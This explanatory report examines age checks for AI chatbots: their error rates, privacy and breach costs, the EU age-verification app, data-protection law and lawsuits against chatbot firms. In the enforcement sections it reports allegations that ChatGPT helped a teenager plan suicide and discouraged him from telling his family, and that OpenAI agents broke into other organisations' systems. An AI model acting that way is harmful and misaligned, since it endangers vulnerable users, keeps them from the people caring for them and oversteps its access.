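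A signal that a user is a minor deserves more trust than a signal that a user is an adult. Few adults would enter their age as 14 on their own phone. A parent setting up a child's phone has a good reason to enter the child's real age, but a teenager setting up her own phone has a reason to lie. A provider could sensibly apply teenage settings whenever a signal indicates a minor, but treat an adult signal as one piece of evidence among several. New York's interim rules draw a similar distinction for self-declared ages.

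Age signals from shared devices err mostly by failing to identify minors. If the signal on a family device describes a parent, the children who use it will appear to be adults. Separate profiles for each family member would solve this if families used them. Schools set up their own devices, so they would need to supply each pupil's age.

An error in a device signal also spreads further than an error in a face scan. If a chatbot's scan misjudges a 15-year-old's age, another service may still get it right, whereas a wrong birth date on her phone goes to every app she installs. But a parent needs to enter the right date only once to protect her in all of them. Nobody has measured how often signals are wrong in practice under AB 1043, because the scheme has not started.

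| Method | What it establishes | Public evidence on missed minors | Main difficulty for adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face scan with a challenge age of 25 | An estimate from one photograph | 1.9% to 52% of 17-year-olds, depending on the algorithm (Hanaoka and colleagues) | Most people aged 18 to 20 fail |
| Identity document alone | That the user has access to an adult's document | No rate comparable with NIST's | Some adults have no document |
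| Identity document with a live selfie | The recorded birth date of the person in the selfie | No rate comparable with NIST's | As above, and the user must share a face image |
| Device or app-store signal | The age that somebody entered or a store verified | None yet for AB 1043 | An adult must correct a wrong entry |
| Age inference | A prediction from behaviour and conversation | About 12% in a leaked figure for ChatGPT | A misclassified adult must appeal |

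### What happened in Australia and Britain

Australia offers the best field evidence, although its age limit covers social media accounts and not chatbots. The eSafety Commissioner surveyed children aged 10 to 15 in November and December 2025 and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*. The second figure is based on 803 children. The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026) attributes the accounts that remained after the first few months to weak age checks.

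Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026), a Reuters report on the same study, notes statistically significant reductions, particularly on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. But 81.5% of the children had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks. This use didn't necessarily break the rules, because the limit applies to accounts and children can watch many videos without one. An account rule would also miss children who use chatbots without logging in. The restriction doesn't seem to have driven children to chatbots. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in their use of AI chatbots.

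An age check can fail because a child is never scanned or because the scan wrongly passes the child. In June 2026 the data company Pureprofile found that 78% of under-16s still used social media. Only 31% had ever had a face scan for age, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16 (AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026)). Children may exaggerate their success, but a pass rate near half is far above the laboratory rates for good algorithms. Those rates come from a different test, however, with an age limit of 18 and a seven-year buffer.

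There is less evidence from the UK, which has enforced age checks for pornography and other material harmful to children since July 2025. No before-and-after survey like Australia's, showing how many minors get past the checks, appears to be public. The closest measure is Ofcom's finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after enforcement began. Age checks that fail to stop minors could explain that result, but so could services that never introduced checks or harmful material on services that aren't required to have them.

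### From the laboratory to a million users

NIST says its evaluation doesn't include live sessions in which a person can try again, or test disguises, cosmetics or deliberate attacks. Its miss rates apply to single photographs, so a service that allows several attempts will miss more minors than those rates suggest. The algorithms it tested are prototypes. Hanaoka adds that a working system usually needs separate software to detect attacks, which the evaluation doesn't score.

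Photographs taken by officials are also better than most selfies. For people aged 18 to 24, Yoti's algorithm had a mean absolute error of 3.3 years on immigration office photographs and 4.3 years on webcam pictures from border crossings. A selfie a teenager takes in a dark bedroom may be worse than either kind of image. Not every algorithm did worse on the webcam pictures, so a provider should test its supplier's algorithm on the kind of images its own users send.

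The laboratory also assumes that every minor reaches the check, and the Australian survey suggests that most do not. If a check reaches a share r of minors and misses a share m of those it reaches, the share of all minors who go undetected is:

1 − r × (1 − m)

In Pureprofile's figures, r (the share of under-16s scanned) is 0.31 and m (the share of those the scans miss) is about 0.5, so face scans leave roughly 85% of under-16s undetected. Scans that miss only 7% would reduce that to 71%, while using the existing scans on every child would reduce it to 50%. These figures are rough because platforms also use other methods, but they suggest that Australian platforms would detect more under-16s by checking more children than by buying a better algorithm. But to scan every child, a platform would also have to scan every adult whose age it doesn't already know.

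## What do age checks cost in privacy and access?

Checking the age of every user of a general chatbot means collecting data from millions of adults to identify the minors. How much privacy those adults lose depends on what the check collects, who keeps it, and whether anyone could connect it to what they have typed. Some people also lose access because they can't complete the check or are afraid to.

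### What each method collects

| Method | What the user supplies | Who holds it | What the service learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age inference (ChatGPT) | Nothing new | OpenAI, in its existing records | An estimate of whether the user is under 18 |
| Selfie or document (ChatGPT) | A live selfie, an identity document or both | Persona, for up to seven days | A birth date or age prediction |
| On-device selfie (Discord) | A video of the face | Only the user's device, according to Discord | The user's age |
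| Age signal (California, from 2027) | An age or birth date typed in at set-up | The operating system's provider | An age band |
| The EU's age-verification app | Proof of age, shown once to an issuer such as a bank | The phone, which stores anonymous proofs | Whether the user is over 18 |

Age inference seems the least intrusive method because users don't have to submit anything. ITIF, which opposes age checks for all users, considers AI age estimation better for privacy than ID checks. But inference uses existing data for a new purpose. ChatGPT's system takes into account the general topics a person talks about, so their conversations become evidence of their age, and they can't easily tell which ones affected the result.

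Outsiders can rarely verify what companies say about deleting data, and the companies' statements sometimes conflict. Discord, a messaging platform popular with gamers, briefly tested the verification software Persona in early 2026. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Discord told British users Persona might store their information for up to seven days, while Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, said the company deletes it immediately after the check. Both statements could be true if seven days is only the upper limit.

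### Linking an identity to a conversation

Someone who signs up for a chatbot with a nickname and a spare email address is fairly anonymous to anyone who steals the provider's records, but an age check can end that anonymity. Persona has to return its result to the right ChatGPT account, so some reference must connect the face or passport in Persona's records with the conversations in OpenAI's. A thief or a government would need both sets of records to put a name to a transcript, though a government could demand them by court order. Prompt deletion at Persona would remove most of this risk. If a chatbot company ran its own document checks and kept the images, a single breach would be enough to link names to transcripts.

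This matters more for chatbots than for most services that check ages. A stolen record from a pornography site shows that somebody visited, but a chatbot transcript can contain what the user wrote about their health, marriage or debts. ITIF cites research by Anthropic on people who turn to Claude about health and wellness, and cases in which people fired their lawyers after relying on AI for legal advice. It also lists stigma among the barriers to mental health care. Somebody who asks a chatbot about self-harm because she feels unable to talk to a doctor has a strong reason not to show her passport first.

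### Breaches

In October 2025 Discord disclosed that an intruder had broken into the systems of 5CA, which handled some of its customer support. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) estimates that the intruder may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*, but they wanted a ransom and had reason to exaggerate.

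5CA had the photos because it reviewed appeals from users who disputed a decision about their age. The intruder may also have obtained names, email addresses, IP addresses and messages to support staff, which could link some users' identity documents to what they wrote. Biometric Update's *Over-retention of age verification data has predictable result in Discord breach* attributes the exposure to keeping the images too long.

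Chatbots that check ages also need an appeals process, and each adult who appeals a wrong estimate must supply a selfie or a document. Raising the challenge age for face scans also sends more adults to a second check, usually of a document.

A much larger theft came to light on 1 September 2026. Krebs (2026) reported in *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* that a criminal service was selling scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driving licences, and that the FBI had opened an inquiry. The service was offering Krebs's own licence as a free sample. Krebs then searched for friends and relatives, with their permission, and found nine. All nine had travelled on or close to the dates stamped on their files, and some had rented cars. A security researcher whose licence was also on sale had shown it at a cannabis dispensary that used a Louisiana company, IDScan, to check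 IDs.

IDScan then confirmed a breach. Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, reports that the company estimated 13 to 15 million people were affected but did not explain how it reached that figure. Repeat scans of the same people could explain part of the gap between 15 million people and 153 million licences, but probably not all of it. According to IDScan's *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026), the intruder had access from 4 April to 2 September 2026.

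Staff made these scans in person, at places such as car rental desks and entertainment venues, so the theft is weak evidence about the security of online checkers such as Persona. But it does show the danger of storing customers' scans in the cloud and using them to verify later ones, as IDScan did.

In February 2026 researchers found nearly 2,500 Persona files openly accessible on a server, though Gioino reports no loss of user data. The files described 269 possible checks, including facial recognition against watchlists and searches for news linking a person to terrorism or espionage. Song replied that the files were front-end code already present on users' devices, and that clients choose which of the 269 checks to use. Nothing in Gioino's account suggests that OpenAI uses the watchlist options for age checks. But a user who submits a passport to prove that she is over 18 can't see which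 options the client has chosen.

EFF, the digital rights group, argued after an earlier breach at the identity-checking company AU10TIX that "it is simply a matter of when the data will be exposed." That is too strong for a check that stores nothing. It is a reasonable assumption about a large collection of documents, and short retention helps less than it may seem to. Suppose a million users verify their ages at an even rate over a year, and the checking company keeps each image for seven days. It then holds about 19,000 images at any moment, against a million at the end of the year if it never deletes any. A thief who copies the database once gets 98% fewer images from the company that deletes. But the intruder at IDScan had access for 151 days. A thief who stayed that long could take every image that arrived in the meantime, plus the seven days' worth already there:

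1,000,000 × (151 + 7) ÷ 365 ≈ 433,000

Keeping the images on users' own devices would have protected them from this thief.

### Who loses access

ITIF notes that not all adults have government ID, though it gives no figure. In TechRadar's *The EU's age verification app has a privacy problem*, Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven in Belgium, warns that the app could exclude people without official papers, such as refugees and migrants. The European Commission's *Blueprint for an age verification solution to help protect minors online* allows people to prove their age with a national electronic identity, passport, identity card or banking app, or through a third party such as a post office. A migrant with a bank account but no passport might therefore still be able to prove their age, but a newly arrived one may have neither.

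Young adults without identity documents are worst off, because a face scan with a buffer (a cutoff set above the minimum age) will probably send them on to a document check. For example, a nineteen-year-old refugee without documents is likely to fail both checks.

Other people have identity documents but good reasons to withhold them. A woman may be planning to leave a violent husband, or an employee may be asking whether her manager's accounting is illegal. Preneel fears that age checks could allow governments "to unmask people who criticize them anonymously." According to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, German law requires digital services to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where that is technically feasible and reasonable, and a system that makes every visitor register for an age check may conflict with this requirement.

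Estimating how many people age checks deter is much harder. In February 2026 Discord announced that it would put all accounts on teenage settings by default. Users objected, pointing to the previous year's theft, and the next day Discord clarified that they had to verify their age only to use age-restricted areas. The episode is evidence that users were angry, but not that they left. General chatbot providers do not appear to have published how many users abandon an age check, although any provider that runs one could count them.

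### Where users go instead

There is better evidence that people move to other services, though that evidence doesn't come from chatbots. CSMaP's *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), by researchers at New York University, argues that badly designed age laws could drive children to the chatbots with the least protection. These could be chatbots from providers based abroad, beyond the reach of regulators, or open-source models that children can run on their own computers, which may have few safeguards.

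Some evidence on the effects of age checks comes from pornography laws. After Louisiana and other American states required age checks, some users turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, and others moved to sites that did not comply. In Britain, non-compliant sites gained many visitors in the month after enforcement began.

These findings show that some users switch, but not how many are children. Adults who dislike showing ID may account for much of the traffic. Pornography sites are also easy to swap for one another, whereas a pupil who leaves ChatGPT may lose saved chats and a tool that her classmates use. But she could keep ChatGPT for homework and use an unregulated chatbot for everything it refuses. The lack of a significant change in Australian children's chatbot use is only weak evidence against switching, because the country's age limit didn't cover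 chatbots.

The harm from switching depends on where the children go, since companion products did much worse than general assistants in the simulated crises that JCOTS describes. Suppose a new law halved the general assistants' failure rate in such crises, from 20% to 10%, but a share s of their teenage users moved to companion products that fail 78% of the time. The law would leave teenagers no better off on average when:

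0.10 × (1 − s) + 0.78 × s = 0.20

Solving gives s ≈ 0.15, so the law would do more harm than good if more than about 15% of the teenagers switched. The halved failure rate is invented, and nobody knows what share would really switch, but it will depend partly on the restrictions. CSMaP warns that teenagers could go elsewhere if they think a separate version for under-18s is inferior. A teenager who loses only sexual role-play has much less reason to look for another chatbot than one who loses memory, long sessions and most personal conversation.

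### How a check can prove age without identity

A privacy-preserving check separates the organisation that learns who the user is from the service that needs to know her age. The EU's age-verification app is a prominent example. The European Commission's *Threat Model* describes how it works:

1. The user installs the app and proves her age once to an approved issuer.
2. The issuer sends her phone a batch of digitally signed proofs. Each states only that the holder is over 18. The recommended batch is 30 proofs, valid for at most three months.
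3. When a website needs to know her age, it sends a fresh random number that her phone must include in the reply. Nobody can then record the reply and reuse it elsewhere.
4. She approves the request with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan, and the app presents one proof.
5. The website checks the issuer's signature against an EU list of trusted issuers. It doesn't contact the issuer, which never learns where she used the proof.

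The app deletes each of these plain signed proofs after one use, so two websites can't recognise the same person by comparing them. But each proof has its own signature, so if the issuer kept a record of the signatures it gave a user and a website shared the ones it received, they could work out that that user had visited the site.

A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, prevents this. The phone performs a calculation on the signed proof and sends the website only the result, which the website checks by a published procedure. The result shows that the phone holds a valid proof from a trusted issuer, but it doesn't contain the signature, so the issuer has nothing to recognise. The European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* has required zero-knowledge proofs since August 2026, with plain signed proofs as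 a fallback. Users' protection will therefore depend partly on how often services use the fallback.

A face scan can protect privacy if the phone estimates the age and sends only the result. Discord says its video selfies work this way. When a company's server does the estimating, the company often learns information about the user, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Briefing Slides February 2026* (2026). Server checks are also vulnerable to injection attacks, in which a user feeds false data into the check, such as a video of somebody else. A company can prevent these attacks by accepting only trusted devices, but far fewer people can then complete the check. Estimating on the phone doesn't solve this problem, because the service still has to trust the phone that sends the result.

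ITIF proposes an opt-in "child flag" that parents would switch on in a device's settings. Services with age-restricted content would have to check for it, and adults would not have to prove their age. The system would collect very little data, but it would protect only children whose parents set the flag, and every site that checks for it would learn that those users are children.

### What is in use, and what remains unsolved

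The EU app has been ready for member states to adapt since 15 April 2026, according to the European Commission's *The EU approach to age verification*. France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland have been piloting it in 2026 as part of their national digital wallets. The Commission wants age verification available throughout the EU by the end of the year, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 member states would miss the deadline for the wallets.

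Chatbots may eventually have to use the EU's age-verification app. On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a Kids Act that would ban children under 13 from social media and require parental supervision until 15, using the app for enforcement (Reuters, *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work*, 2026). The proposal would also extend age checks to AI services, according to Burt's *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (2026). Member states and the European Parliament must still approve it.

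In April the security consultant Paul Moore examined the app's published code and found that the app stored photos and biometric data unencrypted on the phone. The Commission released a corrected version, and Moore said he could bypass that one too. Programmers can fix such faults in the code, and Moore could find them because the code was public. The Commission has recommended that member states submit their versions to independent security checks.

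Other problems would remain even if the app worked perfectly. An older brother can pass the check for a child sitting beside him, and a child who knows her mother's PIN can use her mother's phone. The Commission rates both risks as medium and accepts them, because preventing them would take measures such as continuously scanning the user's face. The app's default method makes it harder to pass the check for someone remotely, because it checks that the phone is near the browser that needs the proof.

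The app currently proves only that someone is over 18. The Commission says developers can easily adapt it to other ages, which chatbot providers would need in order to distinguish a twelve-year-old from a sixteen-year-old. A visitor who doesn't provide proof may be a child, or an adult without a passport or a recent phone.

An anonymous proof of age does not make the rest of the service anonymous. A subscriber who pays by credit card and mentions her employer is identifiable however the provider checks her age. The proof only avoids adding a passport to the data the provider already holds. Anonymous proofs may even encourage more age checks, because any website can request a proof without registering. The Commission accepts this on the grounds that a dishonest site would learn only whether the visitor is over 18.

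### What data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both requires and limits age checks. A service that relies on a user's consent must make reasonable efforts to verify that the user is old enough to give it or that a parent has consented. The minimum age is between 13 and 16, depending on the country. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* summarises guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities. Under that guidance, a check must be proportionate to the risk, collect only the data it needs, and use that data for nothing else. Checking users' documents on every online service would typically be disproportionate, but adult content can justify stronger checks if they protect privacy. The European Commission's guidelines for online platforms add that a provider should choose the least intrusive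 of equally effective methods.

These principles leave little reason to keep a passport image after reading the birth date. American rules address deletion more directly, through New York's chatbot law and the conditions of the FTC's policy statement. For a general chatbot, the European approach favours age checks tied to particular features. It would be hard to justify requiring a passport for help with maths, but much easier to justify checking ages before sexual role-play.

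Data-protection authorities can also penalise a company for checking too little, as the ICO did with Reddit. A company that checks ages may legally need a parent's consent to handle a child's data, but it can't tell whether it needs it until it has handled the data. The FTC has eased this problem under COPPA, but *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* describes it as unsolved in Europe.

The invented chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 4 million are minors. If its provider required identity documents from everyone, it would collect those of 96 million adults, partly to comply with rules meant to limit what companies know about children. With anonymous proofs, it would receive only confirmation that each of these adults is over 18. Banks, post offices and other issuers would still have to establish each adult's age, but they wouldn't learn that the person wanted to use a chatbot.

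## What has enforcement against chatbot companies produced?

The first enforcement against chatbot companies also came under data-protection law, when Italy acted against Replika and ChatGPT in early 2023. American cases rest mostly on consumer-protection and injury law, and courts have tested few of the claims in them. The table separates findings by a regulator or court from allegations not yet proven. A settlement ends a case without a ruling on who was right.

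| Action | Main legal basis | What it has established about minors | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Replika | EU data-protection law | Finding that the company had no age checks | €5 million fine (2025) |
| Italy, ChatGPT | EU data-protection law | Similar finding, in a decision a court later annulled | €15 million fine annulled |
| UK, Snap's My AI | UK data-protection law | Provisional finding only | Closed in May 2024 without a penalty |
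| FTC inquiry into seven companies | Power to demand information | Nothing; the FTC accused nobody | No published findings known |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Negligence, product liability, consumer law | Early rulings on the law, none on the facts | Settled in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Negligence, product liability, consumer law | Allegations | No known ruling on liability |
| Kentucky, Character.AI | Consumer law | Allegations | Filed in January 2026 |
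| Florida, OpenAI | Consumer law, negligence, product liability | Allegations | In state court |
| Eight states, OpenAI | Consumer law | Allegations | Filed on 14 October 2026 |

### Italy and the United Kingdom

On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and it did not block users who said they were minors. Luka needed a legal basis for handling users' data, and the Garante reasoned that a contract could not provide one for minors, who cannot make such a contract under Italian law. The Garante did not have to show that Luka knew any particular child's age.

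In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that in February 2023 the company had no age checks, although it claimed to exclude minors, and that the checks it added later were still deficient.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, partly because of a data breach and partly because OpenAI had no way of enforcing its minimum age of 13. The authority said this exposed children to answers unsuited to their age. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it four weeks later. Existing Italian users then had to confirm that they were 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent, and new users had to give a birth date. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, citing the missing age checks among other violations. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

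Snap added a chatbot called My AI to its messaging app Snapchat in 2023, and teenagers were clearly going to use it. In October of that year, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks to users, including those aged 13 to 17. It threatened to stop Snap from processing their data for My AI. Snap rewrote its risk assessment, and the ICO accepted the new version and closed the case in May 2024. The inquiry improved Snap's analysis of the risks, but there is little public evidence that it changed what My AI told teenagers.

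### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they test for harm to children and teenagers, how they enforce their age limits and how they comply with COPPA. The FTC used its power to study an industry, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

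The FTC does not appear to have published the results. Such studies can take years. The agency demanded information from social media and video companies in December 2020 and reported on it in September 2024. It issued a policy statement on age checks in February 2026, but the statement did not punish any chatbot company. The FTC also referred a separate complaint about My AI to the Justice Department in January 2025, but no resulting case is publicly known.

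### Foreseeability in negligence and product liability

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused harm as a result. Foreseeability matters at each step, but the defendant rarely needs to have known who would be hurt. For example, a company that makes cigarette lighters can foresee that small children will pick some of them up, even if it doesn't know which children.

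Florida courts decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care by asking whether its conduct created a "foreseeable zone of risk" (*McCain v. Florida Power*, 1992). Under this test, a chatbot company can owe a duty to teenagers if it could expect teenagers to use the product and some of them to come to harm. How much care is reasonable depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, and on how burdensome a precaution would be. The injury must also be of a foreseeable kind, and the plaintiff must show that reasonable care would probably have prevented it.

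Strict product liability covers defective products even if the maker wasn't careless, but the usual tests of a defect also refer to what the maker could foresee. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI sets out two of them. A product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way, or if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced its foreseeable risks. A claim for failure to warn concerns dangers that the maker knew about or should have known about.

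A large chatbot company can foresee some harms with near certainty, even if it might not know which users are affected. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If minors did so at the same rate, that would be about 150,000 minors a week, based on a leaked estimate of 100 million weekly users under 18.

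These rules give providers much less advance guidance than a statute would. A family can usually sue only after someone has been harmed, and it must prove what caused the harm. That is difficult after a suicide, which courts have traditionally treated as a separate act that breaks the chain of causation. Many courts now allow exceptions, particularly when the suicide was foreseeable, so evidence that establishes a duty may also help prove causation.

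### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the company had designed its product to draw children into intense relationships, including sexual ones, and had released it without adequate safeguards. Character.AI allowed users as young as 13, so the company could not plausibly deny that it should have expected users his age.

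The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue, including negligence and product liability, and dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Two parts of the ruling matter for other chatbots. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. At that early stage of the case, Conway was not prepared to hold that those words were speech, though she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, including its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas expressed in it. If other courts agree, a missing age check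 can be a design defect even where no statute requires one.

Conway is a trial judge, so her ruling does not bind other courts, and no jury heard the evidence. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, who gave up the chance of a verdict. The companies did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they promised to change anything.

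### The Raine family's suit

Adam Raine, the 16-year-old for whom California named SB 1119, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide and discouraged him from letting his family find out. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued.

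If the last allegation is true, this case is stronger on foreseeability than one that relies on surveys of teenagers, because OpenAI would have had a warning about this particular user. Its duty to respond would hardly depend on whether he was 16 or 26. His age would still affect what response was reasonable, since the company could have contacted a parent.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 reply to the suit, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards, and that he had broken its terms, which require under-18s to have a parent's permission. The argument about seeking help is serious because it bears on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. The argument about terms is weaker, because a provider that doesn't check for a parent's permission can expect many teenagers not to have it, and product liability covers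 misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee. A jury might still reduce the damages if it thought the user shared the blame.

*Garcia* concerned a service built around invented characters, whereas *Raine* concerns a general-purpose chatbot that a student first used for schoolwork. A verdict in *Raine* would therefore be better evidence of how far negligence law protects teenagers who use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

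### From warning letters to state lawsuits

On 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines sued, Iowa joined a coalition of 44 attorneys general in a letter to AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Replika. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (Iowa Attorney General, 2025) describes the letter as a warning about sexual conversations with children and cites internal Meta documents that allowed chatbots to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay" with children as young as eight.

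Such a letter has no legal force, but it makes it harder for a company to claim later that nobody had warned it. Bird said of a further letter that the coalition was "putting the A.I. giants on notice" (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*). However, a warning about sexual role-play does not cover every other risk, and Iowa's later suit against OpenAI is largely about self-harm, violence and medical advice.

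States have mostly sued under consumer-protection laws, which ban unfair and deceptive business practices. Utah sued Snap this way in June 2025, partly over its My AI chatbot. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that the company had exposed children to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. These laws let a state sue without representing an injured child. To prove deception, the state must show that the company's statements were likely to mislead reasonable consumers, but it doesn't have to show what the company knew about any user's age.

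### Florida v. OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The state's ten claims include unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. Many of the incidents it cites involve GPT-4o, a model OpenAI withdrew in February 2026, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*.

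Florida's best evidence that OpenAI foresaw teenage users is OpenAI's own marketing. The complaint reproduces a LinkedIn post in which the company said "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". If that statement was false, the post also supports the deception claim.

The evidence of harm is more mixed. To show that teenagers become dependent on ChatGPT, Florida relies partly on a study whose title refers to "AI Companion Chatbots" and on a Stanford psychiatrist's remarks about chatbots that tell users they are soulmates. Companion products did much worse than general assistants in the simulated crises that JCOTS describes, so findings about them may not hold for ChatGPT. The Raine allegations and a Center for Countering Digital Hate study, in which researchers posed as teenagers, are more relevant because both concern ChatGPT.

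In one claim, Florida argues that breaking COPPA is an unfair practice under state law, though it disclaims any federal claim. It estimates that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in the state, and it infers from "widespread reporting" that OpenAI has the actual knowledge COPPA requires. The FTC looks for knowledge about a particular child, so news coverage is unlikely to be enough. Florida also alleges that children under 13 have told ChatGPT their ages, which would be much stronger evidence, but it names no such child in this claim. OpenAI's records could show whether it had actual knowledge, if the court orders the company to hand them over.

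Florida's law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court found 20,000 affected children and treated each as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. Florida would still have to prove the underlying COPPA violation, because the "should have known" test applies only to the unfairness of the conduct.

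OpenAI and Altman moved Florida's case to a federal court, which returned it to the state court in September 2026. The federal judge found that the court had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law, and rejected the argument that federal law completely displaces those claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The ruling decided only where the case would continue, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that COPPA limits what a state may punish.

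On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the case is decided. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state wants the court to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT, stop OpenAI from collecting under-13s' data without a parent's consent, and restrict design features such as first-person language and techniques that prolong conversations. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Florida bases that last request on incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

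The request concerning minors goes further than the chatbot laws of New York and California, which let a fifteen-year-old use a restricted version. Because OpenAI's age prediction reportedly misses about 12% of minors, a strict ban would in practice require checking the age of every adult in Florida who uses ChatGPT. A judge would have to weigh the free-speech objections to such checks without a trial.

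### The eight states' suits

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The article also reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in September and that dozens of private suits are under way.

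The states allege that the risks to teenagers were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Some also want limits on self-improving AI. As in Florida, combining claims about child safety and rogue AI agents may attract attention, but it gives each court two very different cases to manage.

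OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens eight weeks earlier, and all the states' allegations may predate that version, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The timing hardly matters for penalties, which punish past conduct, but it matters a great deal for an injunction, which is meant to prevent future harm, because OpenAI can argue that it has already fixed the problem. The states can reply that parents received no alerts about suicidal conversations in Common Sense Media's tests.

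### Which product changes can enforcement take credit for?

Companies have often changed their products soon after legal action, but usually several other things were happening at the same time.

| Date | Change | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | ChatGPT asks Italian users about their age | Italy's order, four weeks earlier |
| October–December 2024 | Character.AI adds crisis messages, then a separate model for under-18s | The Garcia suit in October; two Texas families' suit in December |
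| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Raine suit in August |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | More family suits, the FTC inquiry and the GUARD Act |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins age prediction | The Raine suit, the FTC inquiry and California's SB 243 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's suit in June; SB 1119 before California's legislature |

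The evidence that enforcement changed a company's behavior is strongest in Italy. OpenAI added the age question specifically for Italian users, after an order required one, to restore a service it had withdrawn. But users declared their own ages, so the order probably had little effect on how many Italian children used ChatGPT.

The Raine suit probably hastened OpenAI's parental controls, which the company announced within a week of the suit and released by the end of September. OpenAI may well have been working on them already, since a company can't design a whole system of parental controls in a week. The family had asked the court to order parental controls and age verification, and OpenAI then introduced parental controls and a weaker form of age verification. It did not adopt another of the family's demands, that ChatGPT automatically end conversations about self-harm.

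Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat is the most drastic change in the table, and no court or regulator ordered it. In announcing the ban, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators, acknowledging that official pressure mattered. But a company facing several lawsuits also has reason to present its decision as a response to public concern. The ban came about two months before the settlement, so the settlement cannot have caused it, though negotiations may have.

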